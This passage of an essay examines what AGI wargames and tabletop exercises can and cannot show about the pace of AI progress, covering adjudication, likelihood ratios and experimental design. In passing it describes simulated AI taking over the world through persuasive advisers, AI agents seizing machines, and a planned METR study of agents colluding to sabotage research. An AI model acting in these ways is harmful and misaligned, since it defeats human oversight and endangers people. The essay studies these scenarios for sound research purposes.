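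In Intelligence Rising, most decisions are open-ended actions, and the results depend on what the facilitator knows. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the three facilitators' backgrounds for this reason. The facilitators hold doctorates in the history and philosophy of science, computer science, and management information systems. Most of their listed work concerns AI and its risks, and none of it is in military operations. They admit to steering the story "both explicitly and implicitly". They also regularly swap lessons, so a pattern all three noticed doesn't count as three independent observations.

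A political ruling can also decide a military outcome, as happens with nationalisation. If the US team tries to take over a technology company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or may require the government to win a contest of soft power against the company to represent a legal challenge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often benefits China. In one of their examples, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive advantage. China may well be able to take over a company more easily, but the games can't confirm this because the extra hurdles for the United States are based on that belief. The games provide even less evidence of how much cyber power a government gains by owning a company.

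The last ruling of the game is often whether transformative AI is safe. Each team that deploys such a system makes its own safety roll, and the game ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 70% with one system, 49% with two (0.7 × 0.7), and about 34% with three. A close race, in which several teams may deploy, is therefore more dangerous even if every team is as careful as a single winner would have been.

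This may be a fair way to represent the risk if one unsafe system can do irreparable harm whatever the others do. But safe systems might help contain an unsafe one, and companies that use similar methods might all succeed or fail together. Either would improve the odds. If the three systems in this example shared exactly the same flaws, the chance that all were safe would go back up to 70%.

Players can improve their chances by investing in safety research. War generally reduces them because it destroys data centres, leaves the world with fewer researchers and gives teams a reason to rush. Even when countries agree to slow down and nobody cheats, the ending typically still depends on a roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice. In the game, though, the designers and facilitators choose how much depends on the roll.

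### A person playing a superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's exercise has a harder problem, because one player has to portray an AI that is smarter than everyone in the room. Adler admitted after playing that role that a person can't do this.

Adjudicators can compensate by letting an ordinary plan succeed more often than it would for a person. If the player running the AI says "I find a flaw in the Pentagon's network", the gamemaster has to decide whether the AI could find one, and how quickly. If the rulings are too strict, the humans face an opponent no cleverer than Adler, but overly generous rulings let the AI win whenever its player can name a goal, so the gamemaster's opinion of superintelligence decides the outcome.

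Persuasion is particularly hard to adjudicate because the people being persuaded are also players. In the "Optimal China" run described earlier, one participant concluded that AI could take over the world by persuasion before it was superhuman at persuading people. Past a certain level of AI capability, every important person needed an AI adviser to keep up, and those advisers could use conflicts between humans to advance their own goals. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

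If the person playing the president hears the AI player's argument and remains unconvinced, this shows only that one person failed to persuade another, not what a more persuasive AI would have achieved. But if the gamemaster rules that the president gives in, the ruling replaces the human decision that the game was meant to study. One compromise is to tell the president's player that trusted advisers, the press and the opposition all favour the AI's proposal, and leave the choice to the player. The gamemaster would still be assuming that the AI had won over the advisers, but the president's player would at least know about that assumption.

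### From a capable model to military power

Before a capable AI model can help an army, the military has to buy the system, connect it to vehicles and networks, and show that it works in bad weather and under attack. Soldiers also have to learn when to trust it. Meanwhile, the enemy looks for countermeasures, such as jamming, decoys or a similar AI of its own. An adjudicator who goes straight from "the model is superhuman" to "the army breaks through" has decided in a single ruling that the army completed all of these steps and that the enemy's countermeasures didn't stop it.

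An invented formula shows how much that can matter. Let *m* be the gain for a unit equipped with the AI, so that *m* = 5 means it fights as well as five ordinary units. Let *f* be the share of units that have the AI. The average strength of the whole force, compared with what it was before, is

*E* = *f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × 1 = 1 + *f*(*m* − 1).

| Share of units equipped | Strength if *m* = 5 | Strength if *m* = 10 |
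|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Suppose the force needs to double its old strength to break through. The attack fails if only a tenth of its units have the AI and succeeds if half do, whether the AI makes each equipped unit five or ten times as strong. With a tenth of units equipped, each would have to be 21 times as strong to match the result of equipping half the force with the weaker AI. The umpire's unstated assumption about *f*, the fraction of units equipped, could therefore decide the battle even if the players argue only about how good the AI is.

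Adjudicators can include reliability in the same way. If the AI works in a share *r* of engagements and otherwise leaves a unit at its ordinary strength, the formula becomes *E* = 1 + *f* × *r* × (*m* − 1). With *m* = 5, half the force equipped and an AI that works half the time, strength falls from 3 to 2. An enemy that learns to jam the AI reduces *r* further.

Some capabilities don't spread unit by unit. An AI in one data centre might plan operations for the whole force, which would make *f* close to 1 almost at once. A commander with only a few equipped units could also send them all to the place that matters most. The formula is too simple to predict a battle, but to use it, an umpire has to state which of these situations applies in the game.

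Players should hear the answer too, because it can affect what they do next. A team that knows that only a tenth of its forces have the AI might spend its next turn on training and procurement. If the umpire says only that the attack failed, the team may conclude that it needs a more powerful model.

### Written rules and AI umpires

Designers can write such assumptions into the rules instead of leaving them to the umpire. In 2020, Danielle Tarraf and colleagues at RAND did this in a tabletop wargame with explicit rules for AI-enabled vehicles. The AI of that period is now outdated, but the approach is still useful because a reader who thinks the vehicles are too capable can change the rules and play again. Readers can't do this with a ruling that an umpire made on the spot and never wrote down.

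The US Army's Futures and Concepts Center also prepares rules for technology that doesn't exist yet. According to Burns and colleagues, its staff study how each future technology affects the playing pieces that represent each side's units, then decide how to change the rules. One turn takes about six hours. A two-hour AGI exercise can't copy the whole process, but its organisers could write down how much each AI capability helps the forces that have it before the players arrive.

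Adjudicators can also combine rigid rules with judgement. CSIAC's *Hybrid Adjudication* describes an approach in which a computer model calculates a range of likely results, and a dice roll or a referee determines which one the game uses. If the organisers publish the whole range, readers can see whether the game's result was typical or extreme.

A language model might take over some of the umpire's work. In 2022, Startin said that his team hadn't found a satisfactory tool for interpreting what players intend, but hoped that AI would eventually help. Language models can now read an order written in ordinary English and suggest a ruling within seconds. An organiser could submit the same order a hundred times with different values of *f* to find the point at which the model starts to rule that the attack succeeds, which would be too tedious for a human umpire.

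A language model used as an adjudicator has no more experience of wars with superhuman AI than people do. Its rulings would draw on what people have written, including a good deal of speculation about AI. A hundred similar rulings from one model are more like one expert answering a hundred times than a hundred experts agreeing. Writing about computerised adjudication in War on the Rocks, Naval War College wargamers argued that more technology doesn't necessarily make a game more rigorous.

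Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, argued that games would still need human adjudicators because no game system could judge whether a commander had understood what the enemy was fighting for and how to thwart it. Current language models can attempt that judgement. Researchers could test how well they do it using decisions from past wars whose results the models don't already know, though that would rule out most famous battles. No such test exists for a war in which one side has a superintelligence.

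## What an exercise with a fixed pace can show about pace

In most AGI exercises, players watch AI improve very quickly. This is evidence of fast real progress only if the organisers would have shown slower improvement had real progress been slow. Someone who has played several exercises may feel that they have seen such evidence even if they haven't.

### Why fast progress in a game isn't evidence of fast progress

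Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

LR = P(observation | real progress is fast) ÷ P(observation | real progress is slow)

A reader can update a belief by multiplying its odds by a ratio: the chance of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its chance if the belief is false. Suppose a reader gives fast progress a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. A new AI then passes a hard test, which has an 80% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so the odds become 12 to 7, which is a chance of about 63%.

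Now suppose the reader instead takes part in an exercise in which AI becomes superintelligent within a year. If the organisers would have written that script in either world, the observation has a probability of 1 in both. The ratio is then 1, and the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. Extra runs, such as RAND's 52, don't change this, because 1 multiplied by itself 52 times is still 1.

Organisers follow AI closely and may choose fast scenarios partly because real AI is improving fast, so their choice could be evidence about the real pace. If they had a 90% chance of writing a fast script in a fast world and a 60% chance in a slow one, the script would be 1.5 times as likely in a fast world, and a reader's estimate that the world is fast would rise from 30% to 39%. But the organisers were persuaded by test results, new products and forecasts that the reader can look up. A reader who has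 already taken these into account, and then raises the estimate again because of the exercise, is counting the same evidence twice.

Letting players direct the research, as in Intelligence Rising, makes little difference to what an exercise can show about pace. The designers would have required the same amount of research for each capability level even if real AI progress were slower.

The likelihood ratio is 1 only for claims that the script settles, and the players' behaviour can still be evidence about the players. Suppose that officials would ask for a trusted way to check an AI company's claims in 90% of sessions if they lacked one, and in 30% if they already had one. Their request would then favour the claim that they lack one by a ratio of 3.

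### The real part of a simulation

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) distinguishes a game's simulated fighting from its real decision-making. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, points out that if a game gives each team a staff, communications equipment and procedures, the team really does have to gather reports, make decisions and pass on orders. Analysts can treat records of this like experimental data, though most games run only once and so give a single observation. They have to handle the results of the simulated fighting differently. An AGI exercise likewise simulates the AI, but the players' questions, arguments and decisions are real.

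Players sometimes learn facts that are true regardless of how plausible the scenario is. In one homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency discovered that it had to formally request federal help and couldn't assume it would arrive. If the players in an AGI exercise discover that nobody in the room has the authority to shut down a data centre, they have learned something that matters at any pace of AI progress.

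Most other lessons from games are what Rubel calls "indicative". A game can suggest possibilities and possible causal links, but people have to judge how far these apply outside it. Rubel says a session wasn't really a war game if its only data are what participants said. RAND's Day After exercises would mostly fail this test because the players' advice doesn't change what happens next. They are still a reasonable way to learn what officials would want to know and do, but their takeaways are opinions formed in two hours.

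Edward Parson, who works mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, reached similar conclusions in a 1996 chapter, summarised in the blog post *Parson: What Can You Learn from a Game?* (2007). He thought games were unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can rarely repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He also doubted that they were a good way to teach decision-makers the essentials of a complex problem. Teaching this way works only if the game's structure contains insights that are true, important and not outweighed by factors the participants understand better than the designers. For example, an official who plays an AGI exercise may know little about AI but a great deal about how slowly a ministry buys software.

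Parson saw more value in games that help people think creatively, and considered a critical debriefing essential to learning from them. In the debriefing, participants can question whether the problem was realistic and whether its lessons apply elsewhere. This puts them on an equal footing with the designers, which they don't have during play. The debriefing is therefore the best time to ask players whether they found the pace believable.

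### Surprises come from people

The economist Thomas Schelling made perhaps the strongest argument that games can reveal things that analysis can't. In his 1987 essay *The Role of War Games and Exercises*, quoted at length on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), he observed that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Someone planning alone can consider only the enemy moves they think of, but in a game, another person plays the enemy and may think of different ones. By 1964, Schelling was already debating the merits of games with Robert Levine and William Jones in drafts circulated inside RAND. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant.

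Schelling's argument applies to only part of an AGI exercise. Players can surprise the designers with a new kind of treaty or a new way to slow a rival down, but the simulated AI does only what the designers or the gamemaster decide, so it won't hit a technical obstacle that they never thought of. If real AI progress depends on something that hasn't occurred to them, the game won't reveal it unless a player who knows about it speaks up.

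A surprising move also needs to happen only once to be useful, since one example shows that somebody could think of it, but the organisers have to take it seriously. Besides the disputed dice roll in the Japanese navy's Midway game, Rubel describes someone asking what would happen if American aircraft carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question and didn't extend their searches in that direction. The details are doubtful because Rubel's source is Fuchida's book, but the question would have been more useful to the planners than the exact number of bomber hits.

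### How to use results at a different pace

Estimates of how long things take are the easiest results to apply outside a scenario, because readers can compare them with whatever pace of AI progress they think is realistic. Suppose that the players in an exercise want to test a company's new AI before it is released. The officials among them estimate that it would take three months to get legal authority, two to hire testers and four to run the tests, or nine months in total. If the AI is due in 12 months in the scenario, the government finishes in time. The same plan would be too late if the AI were due in six months, and would leave plenty of time if it were due in three years.

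Organisers can't measure those nine months by timing the play, because half an hour of play can stand for months or years. They have to ask people who do the work, and preferably check the answers against real cases. RAND's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) drew on three gaming experiments to compare the quality and quantity of players' decisions with those in real crises.

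The actions players choose are harder to interpret because they depend on the game as well as the players. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND each designed Cold War games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. The article attributes this mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged players' emotions. The two groups also had different training, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the game from that of the players. But an observer's idea of how readily people use nuclear weapons would have depended heavily on which game they saw.

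### Judging claims about AGI in Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots lets players doubt the pace of AI progress more than Robot Insurgency does. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. In the first turn, players learn from US intelligence about China's $200 billion plan to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

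Both turns give players a technical claim about AI to evaluate, implicit in China's timeline and explicit in the company's request. China might miss its 12-month target, and the company may want government support badly enough to exaggerate. Participants recognised that they had to judge these claims. They wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage.

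RAND built the scenario around two unverified claims, so it isn't surprising that the question came up. The participants' responses are more informative. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, and that depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed the first to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants given the same dates therefore assumed different paces. If researchers report only that players "felt they had little time", readers can't tell whether the players were reacting to the 12 months or to what they thought AGI would do.

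Participants also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often advocated capital investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These proposals are useful for understanding what officials might do to speed AI up, but they are weak evidence about what would work, since the exercise didn't test their effects.

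Participants' views about danger also influenced which levers they chose. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The scenario could support either response, so it didn't force participants' choice the way a worldwide AI attack does.

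Organisers could learn more from the players' disbelief by asking each player, before any discussion, how likely China is to succeed within 12 months, and why. Rubel notes that players sometimes object to a scenario to protect themselves in case they lose, so an objection made before anyone has started losing is more likely to be about the scenario itself.

### METR's two simulated days

METR's game shows bottlenecks in more detail. METR expects that by late 2027, AI companies may release models so quickly that METR can't even stay informed without effective help from AI. Kwa therefore wanted to learn how METR's staff would work with much stronger AI, how much faster they would be and what would slow them down.

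The three players, a manager and two researchers, kept their real jobs and priorities. They pretended to have AIs with a time horizon of about 200 hours that ran twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time. Given the relevant context, the AIs could write as well as an entry-level METR employee. Everyone outside METR still had the AI of February 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours.

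Each turn covered half a day and took 15 minutes, with five for a team meeting and ten to simulate about five hours of work. Players filled in a shared spreadsheet with what they and their agents did each hour, and asked Kwa when they needed a ruling. They completed four turns, or two working days, and spent the last 35 minutes debriefing.

The set-up includes METR's rough forecast that 200-hour AIs would exist in 12 to 18 months. Going from 12 hours to 200 takes about four doublings, so the forecast implies a doubling every three to four and a half months. The game didn't test that forecast, and its results would be just as useful if 200-hour AIs took five years to arrive.

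Most players estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they could in February 2026, which means they had done one to two weeks of work in two days. From the lower figure, Kwa calculated how speed might depend on time horizon. If speed rises as a power of the horizon, then

speed-up = (increase in horizon)^*a*, so *a* = ln(speed-up) ÷ ln(increase in horizon).

The horizon rose about 17-fold, from 12 hours to 200. With a 3-fold speed-up, *a* = ln 3 ÷ ln 17 = 1.10 ÷ 2.83, or about 0.39. With a 5-fold speed-up, also within the players' range, *a* = ln 5 ÷ ln 17 = 1.61 ÷ 2.83, or about 0.57.

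| Players' estimate | Exponent | Gain in speed from doubling the horizon | Increase in horizon needed to work 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 0.39 | 31% | About 370-fold |
| 5 times as fast | 0.57 | 48% | About 57-fold |

If horizons doubled every four months, the 57-fold increase in the last column would take just under two years, and the 370-fold increase would take almost three. Both increases depend on the power law being right, which a single comparison can't show. A logarithmic curve fits the 3-fold estimate equally well, but with that curve, a 370-fold longer horizon would make people only about five times as fast, instead of ten.

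Kwa doesn't want to emphasise the speed-up figure. He warns that players may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done, and that results would vary a lot between teams. The players were estimating their own speed on work that neither they nor any AI had done. A more generous gamemaster ruling on hard-to-check tasks might also have produced a higher figure. The evidence is from one team, although Kwa had noticed some of the same themes in his two solo trials.

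He finds the qualitative results more interesting. Agents carried out ideas as soon as players thought of them, which left little time to develop the ideas first. Players spent their time understanding results or, on tasks near the limit of what the agents could do, checking the agents' work. On the second day, one researcher, Nate Rush, was fully occupied just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. A spreadsheet game can reveal this kind of problem fairly well because the players really had to keep track of one another's plans, even though the work was imaginary.

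After the game, Kwa sketched a future METR project on whether AI agents can work together to sabotage research. The project would take about 42 days but need only about eight hours of agent work, not counting the time to run the tests. Most of the remaining time would go to experiments, human work and waiting, including 10 days for access to an unreleased model and 14 days for an AI company to review the findings. If the agents did their eight hours of work instantly, the project would finish less than 1% sooner.

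People can work several times as fast even if each project barely gets shorter, because they can run several projects at once. But a two-day game is too short for anyone to wait through a two-week review. If delays like this accumulate over a few months, the players' estimates may be too high for METR's work as a whole.

Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thinks agents can ease these bottlenecks. A researcher could have an agent predict reviewers' comments or survey results, then use the predictions to revise a report before sending it out. People outside METR were slow partly because the scenario gave them only the AI available in February 2026. In reality, a company reviewing METR's findings would probably have stronger AI too, though its lawyers might still take two weeks.

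Kwa would like to run a version of the game for research on AI itself, which could inform forecasts of AI progress. The designers would choose the agents' abilities but not what the AI researchers got stuck on, so the game could provide evidence about pace. If the researchers found that computing time and human decisions held them up even with excellent agents, that would be some reason to expect AI progress to speed up less than the agents' abilities suggest.

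### Why nobody delayed deployment in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, no team accepted the facilitators' offer to delay the final deployment for safety, though teams playing AI companies had often spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the company teams racing to finish either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

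The game's victory conditions could explain much of this. The designers formalised them in the online version, together with conditions under which everyone loses. Imagine a team that can win on the last turn only by deploying its AI. Give winning a value of 1, ending the game without winning a value of 0, and a catastrophe a value of −*L*. If the AI has a probability *p* of being safe, deploying it has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is better than holding back if

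*L* < *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

If the AI has a 70% chance of being safe, the team should hold back only if it thinks a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as bad as winning is good. In a game, human extinction only means that everyone loses, so *L*, the badness of a catastrophe, may be close to zero, and even a team with a very unsafe AI has reason to deploy it. For a real company's directors, *L* should be enormous.

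Rubel says that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality, partly because there is no "tomorrow" after the last move. Some teams in Intelligence Rising paused earlier in the game, which fits this explanation because a team with several turns left can pause and still win.

But teams may also pause earlier in the game because their rivals are usually further from transformative AI, which makes slowing down less risky. Late in the game, a team that waits may see its rival deploy first or steal its work. Real companies would face this pressure too, so we can't dismiss the result as a quirk of the rules.

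The pauses do show that players in a race will sometimes slow down. To test how much the victory conditions matter, organisers could count a safe ending without deployment as a win, or continue for an unannounced number of turns after the first team deploys. If teams still never waited, fear of rivals would be a much more likely explanation. As things stand, the finding shows that players who know and talk about AI safety won't necessarily act on it when the rules reward going ahead.

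### How a premise turns into a finding

The Naval War College's Global War Game, which ran every year from 1979 to 2001, provides a well-documented case about the speed of military decisions. In the 2000 game, war was about to break out, and the American side had to act very quickly in the first exchanges to avoid catastrophic casualties. The control team had a small group of experts play the national leadership. According to Rubel, who watched the game, its directors put pressure on this group, which then made quick and aggressive decisions. The commanders under them could therefore strike first and win an overwhelming victory.

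The college's report on the game enthusiastically endorsed computer networks that help commanders decide faster. But the scenario had made speed essential, and the directors had removed a major source of delay by hurrying the national leadership. A president who wanted another day of diplomacy might have cancelled out the time the networks saved. Rubel thinks the national leadership was played so unrealistically that the conclusion about speed was invalid. That is one observer's judgement, and faster networks may well be useful in a real war, but the victory wasn't good evidence that they are.

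An AGI exercise could easily produce the same mistake. If the script makes AI improve every month and the player acting as president approves everything within minutes, the side that adopts AI fastest will probably do well. A report might then recommend faster adoption, even though nobody tested what happens when approval takes six months or the AI doesn't work.

Summaries make such mistakes more likely because they tend to leave out how the game works. One of the five insights that Gruetzemacher and colleagues think policymakers need to hear is that states will constantly be catching up with AI unless they regulate the rate of progress or invest in anticipating it. The designers built this pattern into the game, but this is acknowledged only in the main text, so someone who reads only the executive summary could easily think that the pattern emerged from play.

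Counting how often something happens across games can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Rubel imagines two war games in which several ships of the same type sink. In one of them, the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how the staff would handle the reports. An analyst who combined the results could mistake those sinkings for evidence that the ships are vulnerable. The same caution applies to counting the Intelligence Rising games in which companies outpaced governments.

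Press coverage can remove still more context, as in a hypothetical headline like "AI will make researchers five times faster, METR finds". Five times is the top of a range that three people estimated after pretending to have an AI that didn't exist. A reader can often correct such a headline by turning the premise back into an "if". Here, the accurate version would be "If METR had 200-hour AIs and nobody else did, most of the three staff who played the game think they would work three to five times as fast."

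## How designs can treat capability as uncertain

Organisers have to vary the pace of AI progress to find out how much it affects players' decisions. They can repeat an exercise with stronger or weaker AI, leave the AI's arrival to chance, or let participants decide how fast it improves. Researchers have already used repeated games to study nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and military AI, and organisers of AGI exercises could copy their method.

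### A cyber weapon that only some teams had

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) examined whether cyberattacks on nuclear command systems make nuclear war more likely. The researchers ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at ten sites from Argentina to Thailand and online. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Only two handouts differed between teams. From one, the team learned whether it had an "exploit", a secret way to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. From the other, it learned whether it had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbour could do the same to it. The researchers assigned the four combinations at random.

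Teams first faced a takeover of a border region. In a separate, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. In both, teams wrote a plan and chose from the same 16 actions.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
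| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Players with only a vulnerability often said it made them more cautious, in some cases because they doubted their own weapons would work. Many scholars had expected a country that feared losing control of its weapons to use them early. These players still increased the danger in other ways, such as giving junior commanders or automated systems the authority to launch. Teams with an exploit were more aggressive, and many planned to combine it with conventional strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

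The two handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost identical, hedged language, yet players trusted their own cyber weapon more than they feared the enemy's. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, which weakens the comparison between teams with and without one. Players in an AGI exercise could easily do the same, planning as if the AI were superhuman after being told it is mediocre. Organisers should therefore ask players after each session what they believed the AI could do.

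Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. If it had made no difference, they could have concluded that weaker exploits wouldn't either. An AGI exercise could use an extreme capability for the same reason, provided the organisers also run a version without it.

### Experiments on weapons, accuracy and knowledge

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL, the rule-based game from the Project on Nuclear Gaming, to study nuclear weapons with tailored effects. Three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for resources and territory over five rounds. In 209 games, the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons. In another 216, they also had precise low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

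The additional weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%, which was not statistically significant. Even with 425 games, the 95% confidence interval implied by the reported figures runs from about a third lower to about 57% higher, so the result rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

Their regression also implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the SIGNAL games without tailored weapons. In the more violent of the two scenarios that Schneider and colleagues ran, 9% of teams used them. SIGNAL players compete for points on a coloured map, and many joined through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the other game, teams of mostly experienced professionals discussed a crisis. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons, but an experiment can estimate the difference between groups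 that play the same game with different capabilities.

Reddie and Goldblum also gave survey respondents similar scenarios and found that tailored weapons did significantly increase their willingness to escalate. The effect was smaller in the game, so organisers can't assume that officials playing a game will respond to a faster AI the way they say they would when asked.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two exercises in 2023 that varied what players knew about a rival's AI rather than the AI itself. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience, defended an ally against the same nuclear-armed rival, whose moves the organisers had scripted. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had integrated AI into its military and government, and the other group was told that this was unknown.

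The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, their choice of targets or how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation. But in the final round, after the rival had launched widespread conventional strikes, players who knew about the rival's AI preferred limited strikes, while those who didn't chose a stronger conventional response. This could mean that ignorance of an enemy's AI is dangerous, or it could be a false positive. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and with six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 26% (1 − 0.95^6). The finding justifies repeating the experiment with more people.

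A third design, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), varied the accuracy of an AI weapon. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams to advise the US President during a crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, teams set the rules for using the new weapon. The researchers told some teams that it was very accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied how well its crew was trained. In the second move, whatever the team had advised, the President had used the weapon, which had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Teams then faced a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

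China's attitude affected what teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. An AGI exercise that focuses on an AI's technical details might therefore miss what players think the other side wants, which matters most to them.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Was it capability or knowledge? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Cyber access to the enemy's nuclear command, and exposure of one's own | Capability, though no umpire ruled on its effects | 115 teams |
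| Reddie and Goldblum | Types of nuclear weapon | Capability, with effects fixed by rules | 425 games |
| CSIS | Information about a rival's AI | Knowledge | 29 players |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Accuracy of an AI weapon, crew training and China's attitude | Capability, as described to players, though the weapon misfired in every case | 48 teams |

All four experiments treat technology as a fixed set of tools, and none varies when a capability arrives or how fast it improves. They therefore provide a method for studying pace but no results about it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments, funders and think tanks to support more experimental wargames on how AI affects people making hard decisions. It notes that a recent tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command was not specifically an experiment.

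### Why a set of different scenarios isn't an experiment

RAND's Day After AGI scenarios include AI at several levels of capability. Nearly everything else also changes between scenarios, so it is hard to isolate the effect of capability by comparing them.

| RAND scenario | What the AI does | Who is involved | What players have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Takes over machines worldwide | AI agents with no known master | How to contain the agents |
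| Cyber Surprise | Repairs weaknesses in China's networks | China | Whether to act before American access disappears |
| Viral Uplift | Designs a virus | Whoever released it by accident, and others who want similar weapons | How to handle the outbreak and prevent another |
| Two Moonshots | May soon reach AGI | China and an American company | Whether and how to race |

If players were more willing to cooperate with China in Robot Insurgency than in Cyber Surprise, an analyst couldn't tell which difference between the scenarios was responsible. The AI in Robot Insurgency has spread further, but it is also attacking everyone, whereas the AI in Cyber Surprise belongs to China. Running both scenarios 100 more times wouldn't separate the effects of these differences. The AI Futures Project's variants have a related limitation because they change how competent and worried the governments are, but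 not the pace of AI progress.

Even the four runs of Robot Insurgency weren't a controlled comparison. For that, Smith and colleagues would have had to finish revising the script during practice sessions. They would also have had to assign players at random, because the share of officials varied so much between runs.

A better test would change one fact in a single scenario. In one version of Robot Insurgency, the agents could operate almost any factory. In another, they could break into factories but would usually fail to run them. The attack, the expert briefing and the list of options would stay the same. If players in the first version chose much more drastic countermeasures, the difference in the agents' capability would be the likely reason.

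The date is harder to isolate because a later crisis gives defenders longer to adapt. If defences improve in the meantime, the later version differs in two ways. One solution is a "factorial" design, which combines each version of one factor with each version of another:

| | Today's defences | Better defences |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker AI** | 12 groups | 12 groups |
| **Stronger AI** | 12 groups | 12 groups |

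The organiser uses all 48 groups to answer both questions, first comparing the 24 groups with weaker AI to the 24 with stronger AI, then comparing the same 48 by their defences. Testing whether better defences matter more when AI is stronger would require many more groups.

### How many groups it takes

Suppose 30% of groups would recommend sabotaging a rival's AI project if AGI were ten years away, and 70% would if it were one year away. An organiser who runs three sessions with each timeline could easily see no difference, or the opposite difference, by chance.

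The usual calculation sets two risks in advance. A 5% two-sided test means that if pace really makes no difference, the organiser has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one in either direction. A power of 80% means that if the difference is real, the organiser has an 80% chance of detecting it. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *p* is their average, the number of groups needed at each pace is approximately

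*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With 30% and 70%, the two terms in the brackets are 1.39 and 0.54. Their sum is 1.93, which squared is 3.73. Dividing by 0.4², or 0.16, gives 23.3, so the organiser needs 24 groups at each pace.

| Difference to detect | Groups at each pace | People in total, with 12 in a group | People in total, with 5 in a group |
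|---|---|---|---|
| 30% against 70% | 24 | 576 | 240 |
| 40% against 60% | 97 | 2,328 | 970 |

A swing from 30% to 70% is very large. If the true effect is half as large, the organiser needs about four times as many people to detect it.

By October 2025, RAND had run enough sessions for an experiment with 24 groups at each of two paces. Its 52 sessions would have provided 26 groups at each pace if they had all used one scenario. But RAND would then have learned much less about the variety of possible crises, so using more than one scenario wasn't necessarily a mistake.

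The same calculation applies to the experiments above. If the 48 teams in the Taiwan crisis split evenly, 24 had the accurate weapon and 24 had the inaccurate one. With groups that small, a finding of no effect makes a swing as large as 30% to 70% unlikely but does little to rule out smaller ones. In the game on nuclear command, about 29 teams had each pair of handouts. It would take about 210 teams of each kind to reliably detect a difference between 41% and 28% of teams on nuclear alert, so that difference may well be chance. The pattern of nuclear use is more convincing, because every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit.

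Organisers have to count groups rather than players in this calculation, even if each player fills in a separate form. Players who have just heard the same persuasive colleague don't give independent answers. This is a further problem for CSIS's comparison, whose 29 players discussed the crisis in only a few rooms.

Organisers should also decide beforehand which choice they will count, because after 48 sessions of free discussion an analyst can nearly always find something that the fast groups did more often.

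### Leaving the arrival date to chance

Comparing two fixed paces can show how pace affects decisions, but each group still plays to a fixed timetable. Real governments have to act without knowing when, or whether, a capability will arrive, and a game can reproduce that uncertainty with dice.

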